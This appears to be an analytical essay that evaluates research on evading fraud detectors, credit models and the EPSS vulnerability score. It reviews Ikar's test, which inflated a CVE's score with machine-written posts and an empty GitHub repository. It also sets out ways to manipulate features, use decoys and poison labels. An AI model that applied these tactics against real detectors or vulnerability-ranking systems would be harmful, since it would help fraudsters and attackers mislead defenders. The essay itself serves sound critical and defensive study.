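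Comparing GAMER with a detector that used each feature half the time better isolates the benefit of knowing the costs. GAMER's F1 was up to 16.4% higher on IEEE-CIS but at most 1.7% higher on CreditCard, and attacks on it succeeded up to 31% and 33% less often, respectively. However, the two detectors also used different numbers of features. In these experiments, Tan and colleagues estimated Δ*U* as √(*BC*), where *B* is the fraudster's budget, which makes *p* equal to √(*C*/*B*), up to a maximum of 1. With a budget of 500, GAMER would use an average feature about 17% of the time. A fairer comparison would hide the same number of features in both detectors and vary only which ones.

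The attack may also have been too weak. Against a detector that picks features at random, an attacker should look for changes that work on average over many random picks, but the paper doesn't describe any such averaging.

### A real wave of falsified transactions

The more valuable test used payments between businesses on the platform. The training data ran from October 7 to November 26, 2022, and the test data from November 28 to January 28, 2023. Each transaction had 302 features, and customers' complaints determined which counted as fraud. After January 1, attacks increased so sharply that the platform's loss rate doubled that month. Its risk-control department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the existing detector and were falsifying transactions to exploit them.

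Security experts at the company sorted the features into three groups by how much they cost to falsify. They then priced one representative feature from each group, assuming that a successful fraud pays $100:

| Group | Cost | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | $81.00 | 0.90 |
| Medium cost | $72.25 | 0.85 |
| Low cost | $42.25 | 0.65 |

Over the whole test period, GAMER raised F1 from 0.550 to 0.683 with a neural network and from 0.534 to 0.666 with LightGBM, both gains of about 24%. Tan and colleagues applied adversarial training only to the neural network, where its best F1 was 0.583. Their headline gain of 67.5% comes from a separate day-by-day comparison between GAMER and its own Completer, and they don't reconcile it with the 24% gains.

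The daily results fit their explanation. The Completer's F1 fell sharply after January 1, while the Selector and GAMER held up better. But complaints show only that a transaction was fraudulent, not that someone falsified its features, so new kinds of fraud or seasonal changes in trade could explain part of the drop.

This evidence comes from real adversaries, which is rare in studies of evasion, but it is a weak test of the cost estimates. Tan and colleagues collected the estimates before training the models, but they tested everything on old data, so the experts may already have known which features the January fraudsters had falsified. Tan and colleagues also describe the costs as averages of the experts' separate judgements, yet the costs are exactly the values that make the probabilities come out at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65. Averages would be unlikely to do so by chance, so someone may have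 chosen the probabilities first.

Tan and colleagues could have used their data to check the estimates directly. If the estimates were right, the January fraudsters should have falsified low-cost features more often than high-cost ones, but the paper doesn't report which features changed. It also doesn't compare GAMER on the real transactions with a detector that uses every feature equally often, say 80% of the time. Such a detector might have done just as well, because the three probabilities are so close. The paper therefore uses the estimates to build the defence without testing their accuracy.

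Tan and colleagues also report that after the platform deployed GAMER, fraudsters' estimated costs rose by about 20%, daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%, and regulators' data showed attackers moving to other payment platforms. The paper gives no dates for these figures, no comparison group and no method for estimating the costs. If fraudsters did move elsewhere, the platform benefited, but total fraud may not have changed much.

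### The 2019 attack on Taobao's detector

An earlier study, *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019), gives a sense of how much a fraud detector can depend on features that are easy to change. The researchers, several of whom worked for Taobao's owner, Alibaba, attacked the neural network that Taobao used to find fake purchases, which sellers arrange to raise their items in its rankings.

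The features fell into two groups. Those the attack could manipulate counted how often a buyer had interacted with each category of item in the past month, for example by adding something to the shopping cart. The others included prices and suspicion scores based on past purchases. The attack could add interactions, but it couldn't remove any or change the other features.

Thirty added interactions reduced the detector's average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC, from 0.892 to 0.238. The lowest result was 0.205, under a different limit that allowed up to 36 added interactions if the attacker spread them over 36 categories. When buyers already had some recorded interactions, adding 20 more let 54% of their previously detected fake purchases evade the detector. These buyers had 377 interactions on average, so 20 more was an increase of about 5%.

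Outsiders would struggle to repeat this. Two of the three attack methods used the model's gradients. The third, which produced the 0.238, needed only the model's score for each version it tried. A seller wouldn't normally see Taobao's fraud scores, let alone be able to request thousands of them, though Guo and colleagues argue that needing only scores makes the method practical for real attackers. The researchers trained the attacked model for the experiment and ran it on stored transactions, without sending anything through the live platform, although the paper calls the target Taobao's deployed detector.

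To show that fraudsters could make the changes the attack had chosen, Guo and colleagues cite confirmation from Taobao's experts. They also point to a script, from a service that sells fake purchases, that visits other items before buying the intended one. But the script visits items at random, and the researchers found that random additions had little effect on the detector. The attack worked because it used information about the model to choose which categories to add, so attackers needed that information as well as control over the counts.

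The division into two groups was only a rule for building the attack, so the results can't show whether attackers could have changed prices and suspicion scores. Making a prediction would have meant stating in advance how much average precision would fall, or which of several detectors the attack would degrade most.

Guo and colleagues defended the model by retraining it on examples from their fastest attack. Average precision then stayed at 0.859 or above under every attack they tried, including those that added up to 50 interactions. Taobao has trained its deployed detector this way since its November 2018 shopping festival. The attacker could still change the same features after retraining, as with Li's LightGBM.

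### Constrained attacks on financial tables

Later research has enforced stricter rules about which rows are possible. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on LCLD, a set of credit applications with 28 features and nine formulas that relate features to one another. Two of the models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which their developers train in advance on large amounts of artificial data. Instead of training a model, a user supplies labelled examples alongside each new case.

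The attack first followed the model's gradients, if it had any, then switched to a genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most promising altered rows. It had full access to the models and the labelled examples. The percentages below are for the class of applications whose predicted label the attack tried to change.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
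| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 20% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 57% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 83% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 85% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 85% |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% | 0.0% | 100% |

The attacks on all the models followed the same rules and the same limit on the size of changes, so differences in the attacker's control over the features can't explain the range from 20% to 100%. Model type doesn't explain it either, since neural networks ranked both first and last. Doubling the permitted size of changes made little difference for the two foundation models, which suggests that the size limit wasn't constraining the attack.

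The choice of surrogate also mattered a lot. When Djilani and colleagues used a neural network called VIME to build the altered rows, XGBoost classified only 10.2% of cases correctly, about the same as when they attacked XGBoost directly. When they used STG, it classified 58.5% correctly, so a defender who tested only with STG would have thought XGBoost fairly safe.

Djilani and colleagues also made a foundation model more resistant to attack without retraining it. They replaced some of the labelled examples with altered ones, which raised the model's accuracy under attack on LCLD from 9.9% to 41.2%.

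Credit scoring differs from fraud detection because an applicant usually wants a loan and is bound by its terms. The rules in this experiment keep the numbers in an application consistent with each other, but they ignore how hard each change is to make. Raising a stated income and acquiring a longer credit history may count as changes of the same size, although the first takes a moment and the second takes years. The study did not estimate attackers' control over the inputs beforehand, and it used the rules only to build the attack.

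The same is true of *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* by Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026). It compares neural networks with kernel machines, which score a new case by its similarity to training cases, and finds that kernel machines generally lose accuracy more gradually under attack. Most of its experiments use images. One of its three tabular datasets, Bank Marketing, comes from finance, but the people it describes have no obvious reason to evade the classifier.

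### Predicting losses customer by customer

Doytshman and colleagues did make a prediction first. Their fraudability score estimates how much money a thief could take from a particular customer's account without detection. They reasoned that a strange purchase stands out more in the account of someone who always buys the same things than in that of someone with erratic habits.

The method has six stages:

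1. Choose a sample of customers.
2. Record their transactions.
3. Train a surrogate detector on these records. It compresses and reconstructs sequences of ten transactions, and flags a sequence that it reconstructs badly.
4. Insert artificial frauds into each customer's records, and add up the money from those the surrogate misses. This total is the customer's score.
5. Train a second model to predict the score from a summary of the customer's habits, such as the average and spread of past purchases.
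6. Use that model to score new customers.

The data came from an online shopping platform and covered 3.2 million transactions by 556,256 customers between 2010 and 2012. Doytshman and colleagues kept only customers with at least 30 transactions, which left 6,405, or about 1% of the total. The results may not apply to occasional shoppers, whose accounts give a detector much less data.

For the test, the researchers inserted frauds into the accounts of the 100 customers with the highest predicted scores and into those of randomly chosen customers. They then checked whether a different type of detector, trained on different data, caught the frauds. The four kinds of fraud ranged from random purchases to purchases optimised against the surrogate. The results here come from a version of the method that used data on 1,921 customers and predicted the scores with a random forest.

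| Kind of fraud | Undetected, random customers | Undetected, highest scores | Money per customer, random | Money per customer, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random purchases | 24% | 38% | €215 | €574 |
| Amount imitates the customer's next purchase | 36% | 58% | €245 | €540 |
| Optimised for late detection | 93% | 99% | €2,532 | €3,196 |
| Optimised for profit | 87% | 92% | €2,747 | €3,511 |

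The scores identified customers who were more vulnerable to each of the four kinds of fraud. They helped most with unsophisticated fraud, where the thief's takings more than doubled. Optimised fraud already got past the detector about nine times in ten, so choosing the right victim could add little. The 54% increase in profit given in the abstract is close to the result for profit-optimised fraud when the method had data on all the customers. It isn't clear which customers would then have been left for an independent test.

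Doytshman and colleagues computed the scores before the test attacks and checked them against a detector that the method hadn't used, so the prediction could have failed. The test was still easier than a test under real conditions, because the researchers chose the kinds of fraud and inserted them into stored records, where no shop could reject the order and no customer could notice it.

The comparison with random customers is also a weak test. High scores went with larger average purchases, longer gaps between purchases and more variable amounts. A thief who picked the biggest spenders might also have taken more money, especially when the fraud imitated the customer's usual amounts. The rise in the share of undetected frauds is harder to explain this way, but ranking customers by how much their spending varies might have produced the same rise without any simulated fraud. Doytshman and colleagues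 don't test either ranking.

We also learn little about controllability from the prediction, because the thief could change the same three things in every account: the amount, the type of item and the time. Customers differed instead in how far a fraudulent purchase lay from the detector's threshold. To test an estimate of control, the researchers could have limited some thieves to changing only the time and others to changing only the amount, predicted the losses for each group, and then run the attacks. They could also have estimated what a thief would give up by making each change, since a thief who has to buy something easy to resell can't always choose the item that looks most normal for the victim.

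## Compare predictions with attacks on vulnerability ranking

To change a vulnerability's EPSS score, someone has to change what public sources contain about it, and anyone can contribute to some of those sources. In December 2024, a researcher at a security company reported changing a score in the live system this way, but the change was tiny and may have had another cause.

### From public records to a daily score

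The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes a new score every day for each vulnerability with a CVE identifier, the standard public reference number. Empirical Security generates the scores, according to its *EPSS Models*.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. That version had 1,477 features per vulnerability, such as the vendor, the type of weakness and whether exploit code was public. The labels came from companies that run network sensors around the world. From July 2016 to December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target wasn't vulnerable.

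The model is XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The third version used 65 rounds. Ten extra posts about a vulnerability change its score only if they move the post count across one of the trees' split values.

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that software refreshes the features each day and runs the trained model on them. This step doesn't use data on recent exploitation, and FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Free scores that revealed recent attacks would devalue the data that companies share. A model given this data would also treat vulnerabilities with no recorded attempts as safe, when the sensors may have missed the attempts.

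The fourth version came out in March 2025. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* lists new inputs, including mentions in hundreds of web sources, the vulnerabilities that the search engine Shodan scans for, and reports from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Version 4 also added malware activity and detections on individual computers to the exploitation data. The fifth and current version came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* mentions improved data feeds and a better classifier for published exploit code, but doesn't list all the inputs.

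In the developer's own tests on data from May 4, 2026, the fifth version scored 0.633 and the fourth 0.514. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Jacobs and colleagues reported a PR-AUC of 0.7795 for the third version, but that was on data from December 2022, so the lower scores don't show that the newer models are worse.

Defenders mostly use EPSS scores to decide what to patch first. FIRST has never recommended a threshold, but it gives an example from October 2023. Patching every vulnerability with an EPSS score of at least 10% would have meant patching 2.7% of all vulnerabilities and would have covered 63.2% of those exploited in the next 30 days. Patching every vulnerability with a CVSS severity score of at least 7 would have covered 82.2% but required patching 57.4% of all vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Dependabot helps users focus on the most important alerts*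 (2025) reports that only about 0.5% of vulnerabilities have an EPSS score above 50%.

### Who can change the inputs

The table sorts the third version's inputs by the kind of control an outsider has over them. An outsider is someone who neither made the vulnerable software nor runs any of the databases. Control is "indirect" when someone else has to accept the outsider's contribution.

| Input | Features | Outsider's control |
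|---|---|---|
| Number of Twitter posts in the last 7, 30 and 90 days | 3 | Direct |
| Published exploit code | 3 | Direct on GitHub, indirect on Exploit-DB and Metasploit |
| Coverage by security-testing tools | 4 | Indirect |
| References in the public record | 17 | Indirect |
| Lists kept by CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), Google and Trend Micro | 3 | Mostly uncontrollable |
| Description, severity, weakness type and vendor | 1,446 | Uncontrollable |
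| Age | 1 | Uncontrollable |

Anyone can therefore change the three post counts and the GitHub flag, which are four of the 1,477 features. That share alone is a poor guide to how much an attacker can affect the ranking, because 1,096 of the features identify vendors, and most of those are zero for any given vulnerability.

The model's reliance on each feature is more informative. Jacobs and colleagues ranked the features using SHAP values and found that exploit code was the most influential group. The most influential single feature was the number of references in the public record, followed by the phrases "remote attackers" and "code execution" in the description, then exploit code on Exploit-DB. None of these is among the four features that anyone can change, so an outsider should usually be able to change a score only slightly. The ranking is an average, though, and Jacobs and colleagues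 found cases in every group where a feature contributed a lot.

The Twitter counts had little protection against fake posts. They excluded retweets, but Jacobs and colleagues did not try to check what a post said or filter out automated accounts. On the median day, 1,308 posts mentioned a vulnerability. There were nearly 200,000 vulnerabilities, so most old ones had few or no posts, and a handful of fake posts would be a large relative increase. All three counts would return to normal within 90 days after the fake posting stopped, whereas a repository stays until someone removes it.

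The labels change if the vendor is the one manipulating the inputs. Software companies often write the public records for their own products, and the fourth version uses the companies' information when the US National Vulnerability Database has none. A vendor that wanted a flaw to look less urgent could describe it in milder terms, which might remove one of the influential phrases. Someone with a motive to lower the score would then partly control the features in the largest row of the table.

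FIRST doesn't publish the model, its code or its data, so an outsider can't calculate which change would work best. But the scores are public, so anyone can query the model for free, though slowly, by making a change and checking the next day's score.

### Raising a score and hiding a threat

An outsider can add posts and code but can't delete other people's, so they can only increase the inputs that anyone can change. If a vulnerability has 40 genuine posts, an outsider can raise the count to 60 but can't lower it to 30. If working exploit code is already on GitHub, the exploit-code flag stays at 1 whatever the outsider does.

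Increasing a feature's value doesn't necessarily raise the score. Boosted trees can learn that a higher value means lower risk, at least in combination with other features, and the published settings for the third version include no rule to prevent this. FIRST raises the similar possibility that attackers may lose interest in a vulnerability once it is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, because defenders prioritize patching it. Still, discussion and exploit code are mostly associated with higher risk, so adding them is more likely to raise a score than to lower it.

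A team that patches every vulnerability scoring above a threshold does one unnecessary patch for each one that someone pushes over it. Lowering a score is potentially much worse, because the team may leave a vulnerability unpatched when attackers are about to use it.

These two risks are less separate if the team can patch only a fixed number of vulnerabilities. Suppose it patches the 100 highest-scoring ones each month, and a dangerous one ranks 95th. If an attacker lifts ten harmless ones above it, the dangerous one drops to 105th and stays open for another month, although its own score hasn't changed. If the team instead patched everything above a fixed score, it would have patched the dangerous one along with the ten decoys. However, the decoys have to affect software the team runs, and each has to rise a long way, so the attacker needs knowledge of the target and far more influence over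 the scores than anyone has demonstrated.

An attacker can also keep a score low much more simply, by not publishing or discussing an exploit they have written. Until others publish or discuss it, the features contain no trace of it.

### The test on CVE-2017-1235

*Exploiting Trusted Systems* (Ikar, 2024) reports the live test. Ikar works for Morphisec, which sells a product for prioritizing vulnerabilities. He tested only CVE-2017-1235, an old flaw in IBM WebSphere MQ 8.0, software that passes messages between programs. The flaw lets a logged-in user crash part of a client application.

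Ikar inflated two signals, social media mentions and public exploit code, using machine-written posts and a code repository that contained no exploit. He reports that the score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and the percentile from the 41st to the 51st.

Ikar's figures must be percentages, meaning the EPSS score rose from 0.1% to 0.14% (0.001 to 0.0014 as a probability). EPSS probabilities run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 would normally mean a 10% chance of exploitation, which can't be right for a vulnerability at the 41st percentile. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, put a 10% score at about the 88th percentile in 2022, and in FIRST's October 2023 example, only 2.7% of vulnerabilities scored that high. Later records also fit this reading. cvefeed.io's *CVE-2017-1235* gives 0.35% at the 57th percentile in June 2025, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2017-1235* gives 0.6% (0.0060)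 at about the 70th percentile in May 2026.

If the new score were accurate, attackers would exploit one more vulnerability a month for every 2,500 like this one. The percentile makes the change look larger because so many vulnerabilities have scores close to zero, where a rise of 0.04 percentage points is enough to overtake a tenth of them.

Hardly any patching decision would have changed:

| Rule | Cut-off | Compared with 0.14% |
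|---|---|---|
| Best F1 for the third version | 36% | 257 times as high |
| FIRST's example | 10% | 71 times as high |
| Same coverage as patching CVSS 7 and above | 8.8% | 63 times as high |
| A very cautious team, in FIRST's discussion | 1% | 7 times as high |

A rule based on percentiles would be affected only if its cut-off fell between the 41st and 51st, which would mean patching about half of all known vulnerabilities. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. At most, someone choosing between two flaws with nearly identical low scores might have patched this one first.

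### Whether the fake signals caused the rise

Ikar acknowledges that something else could have raised the score, but he considers this unlikely because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. However, other vulnerability scores that had rarely changed also changed that month. cvelogic's *CVE-2017-1300* shows a score that stayed at 0.12% from March 2023 until December 17, 2024, then rose to 0.16%. That is the same increase of 0.04 percentage points, two days before the date on Ikar's post. cvelogic's *CVE-2017-12233* shows another score rising from 0.35% to 1.95%, also on December 17.

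These changes could reflect a data source update that affected many vulnerabilities at once. cvelogic's *CVE-2017-2235* shows no change in December 2024, so any such update didn't affect all of them. Ikar doesn't say when he added the signals or when the score moved, so we can't tell whether his vulnerability was part of the same shift.

A second candidate is an edit on November 21, 2024, that looked automated. It added three references to the public record for CVE-2017-1235, duplicating the three already there. The number of references was the most influential feature in the third version of EPSS, which was still in use. The duplicates could have raised the count that EPSS used, but it is unclear whether they did.

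cvefeed.io's record also lists two GitHub repositories for the vulnerability, created on July 12 and November 9, 2024. If Ikar's is one of them, the references changed after he created it and before he published his results. And if his is the November one, somebody else's code may already have set the GitHub flag to 1, although Ikar says he chose this vulnerability because GitHub had no exploit code for it. In that case his repository would have added nothing, and only the posts could have had an effect.

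The test shows that an outsider can place false signals in sources that EPSS uses. It doesn't show how much the false signals moved the score, or which of the two kinds of signal moved it. Tests on live systems are normally among the stronger kinds of evidence, but that doesn't help much here because the test had no comparison group.

The developers could settle the question without altering any public source by taking a stored set of features, raising the post counts or setting the GitHub flag for a random sample of vulnerabilities, and running the model again. These edited rows would be realistic, unlike many edited rows of network traffic, because an outsider can produce a post count of exactly 20. The test would also show how many vulnerabilities are close enough to 10%, or any other threshold, for a false signal to push them over it.

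### Academic tests and later changes

Researchers had studied false signals long before Ikar's test. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (2015), Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș predicted exploits from Twitter posts and tested the predictor against simulated adversaries. Suciu and colleagues used Twitter-based exploit prediction again in 2018, as one test case for the FAIL model. The paper on the third version of EPSS, which Suciu co-wrote, cites both studies and calls the potential impact of such attacks "well understood."

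The effect sizes in the older results probably don't carry over to EPSS, because a predictor built mainly on posts relies on them far more than a model that also uses official records, exploit databases and testing tools. Such a predictor may also use the wording of posts, in which case a convincing fake has to resemble genuine posts about exploited vulnerabilities. The third version of EPSS used the number of posts but not their content. Fake posts are easier to write for EPSS as a result, but each kind of signal has less influence.

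In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues raised the concern that attackers could manipulate vulnerability rankings through GitHub and Twitter, but left it for future work. They had no evidence of real attacks and argued that using many separate sources limits what an adversary can do. This argument holds only if the sources are hard to influence together, and one person can create both fake posts and a fake repository in an afternoon.

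Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploit Assessment Tool EPSS Exposed to Adversarial Attack* covered Ikar's test but included no comment from FIRST. The announcements of EPSS's fourth and fifth versions don't mention manipulation, although some of the changes are relevant to it. The fourth version dropped several sources that had stopped updating, but the announcement doesn't name them, so it's unclear whether Twitter is still an input. The fourth version also added web mentions from hundreds of sources. An outsider could get a false claim into some of them but would struggle to influence most.

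The fifth version's improved exploit-code classifier should make empty repositories less useful to attackers if it examines what the repositories contain. Checking the contents is clearly feasible, since Exploit Intel's page tags the repository from Ikar's test as a "STUB." Empirical Security says only that the classifier is better at identifying repositories that may indicate a higher risk, and gives no figures for how often fake ones still get through.

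Routine changes to the model can move a score much more than the manipulation did. OpenCVE's *CVE-2017-1235* lists a score of 2.3% for the vulnerability just after the fifth version's release, up from 0.6% the month before, an increase about 40 times the one Ikar reported. The score for CVE-2017-2235 rose from 0.31% to 1.48% on the release date. Both vulnerabilities are now above a 1% threshold that neither had reached in May, so a team that keeps its old threshold after a new release may end up with a very different list of patches. Ikar advises teams to investigate any sudden change in a score, but they would first need to check whether thousands of other scores changed on the same day.

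### False exploitation records

An attacker using poisoning would target the labels instead of the features. The sensors count all attempts equally, whether against a decoy machine or a real company. Jacobs and colleagues say they can't distinguish researchers' activity from criminals', though they don't believe the researchers' share is significant. So an outsider can, in principle, create false exploitation records.

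The effect would be slow and hard to aim at one vulnerability. The developers use exploitation data only when they train a model, so a false record doesn't change the next day's score. In its FAQ, FIRST promises at least two model updates a year, but the last three numbered versions came out in March 2023, March 2025 and June 2026. A new model would learn from the false record that vulnerabilities with those features are more dangerous, which would spread the effect over every similar vulnerability. The genuine records, which by 2025 covered about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month, would also dilute the effect.

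Here too, attackers can add records of exploitation attempts more easily than they can remove them. An attacker can't erase other people's attempts from the sensors' records, but can try to keep their own out. Most of the sensors behind the third version recognized known attack patterns, so they missed exploitation for which nobody had written a pattern. They also sat mainly at the edge of company networks, where they record little of what happens to medical devices or industrial equipment. Successful, quiet exploitation in those places trains the model to treat the vulnerability as safe. This can happen without tampering, and a list of controllable features wouldn't reveal it.

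### How attackers may respond to patching rules

Attackers can also exploit the scores without manipulating them. If most defenders patch only high-scoring vulnerabilities, those below the threshold stay unpatched, and anyone can look them up. Jacobs and colleagues describe this possibility and say they know of no evidence that it has happened.

In an invented example, many organizations have the same two vulnerabilities, A and B, and time to patch only one this month. A criminal earns 10 from attacking A at each organization that hasn't patched it, and 6 from attacking B. Everyone patches A because it has the higher EPSS score, which gives the criminal an incentive to switch to B and earn 6 from each organization.

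Now suppose a share *p* of the organizations patches A and the rest patch B. On average, attacking A earns 10(1 − *p*) and attacking B earns 6*p*. These are equal when *p* = 0.625, and the criminal then earns 3.75 from either attack. That is over a third less than the 6 they earn when every organization patches A. Tan and colleagues' fraud detector hides features at random for the same reason.

Attackers respond more slowly in practice because real organizations have different systems and don't coordinate, and because an attacker who switches from A to B may have to write a new exploit. Attempts against B also eventually enter EPSS's training data, and later models give similar vulnerabilities higher scores. The risk lasts from the switch until the next model is released.

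The third version's accuracy declined only slightly in the two years after its release, according to Empirical Security. It should have fallen much more if attackers had moved to low-scoring vulnerabilities in large numbers and the sensors had detected the move. This rough check works best for mass exploitation. It would miss an attacker who used a low-scoring vulnerability against a single target where there was no sensor.
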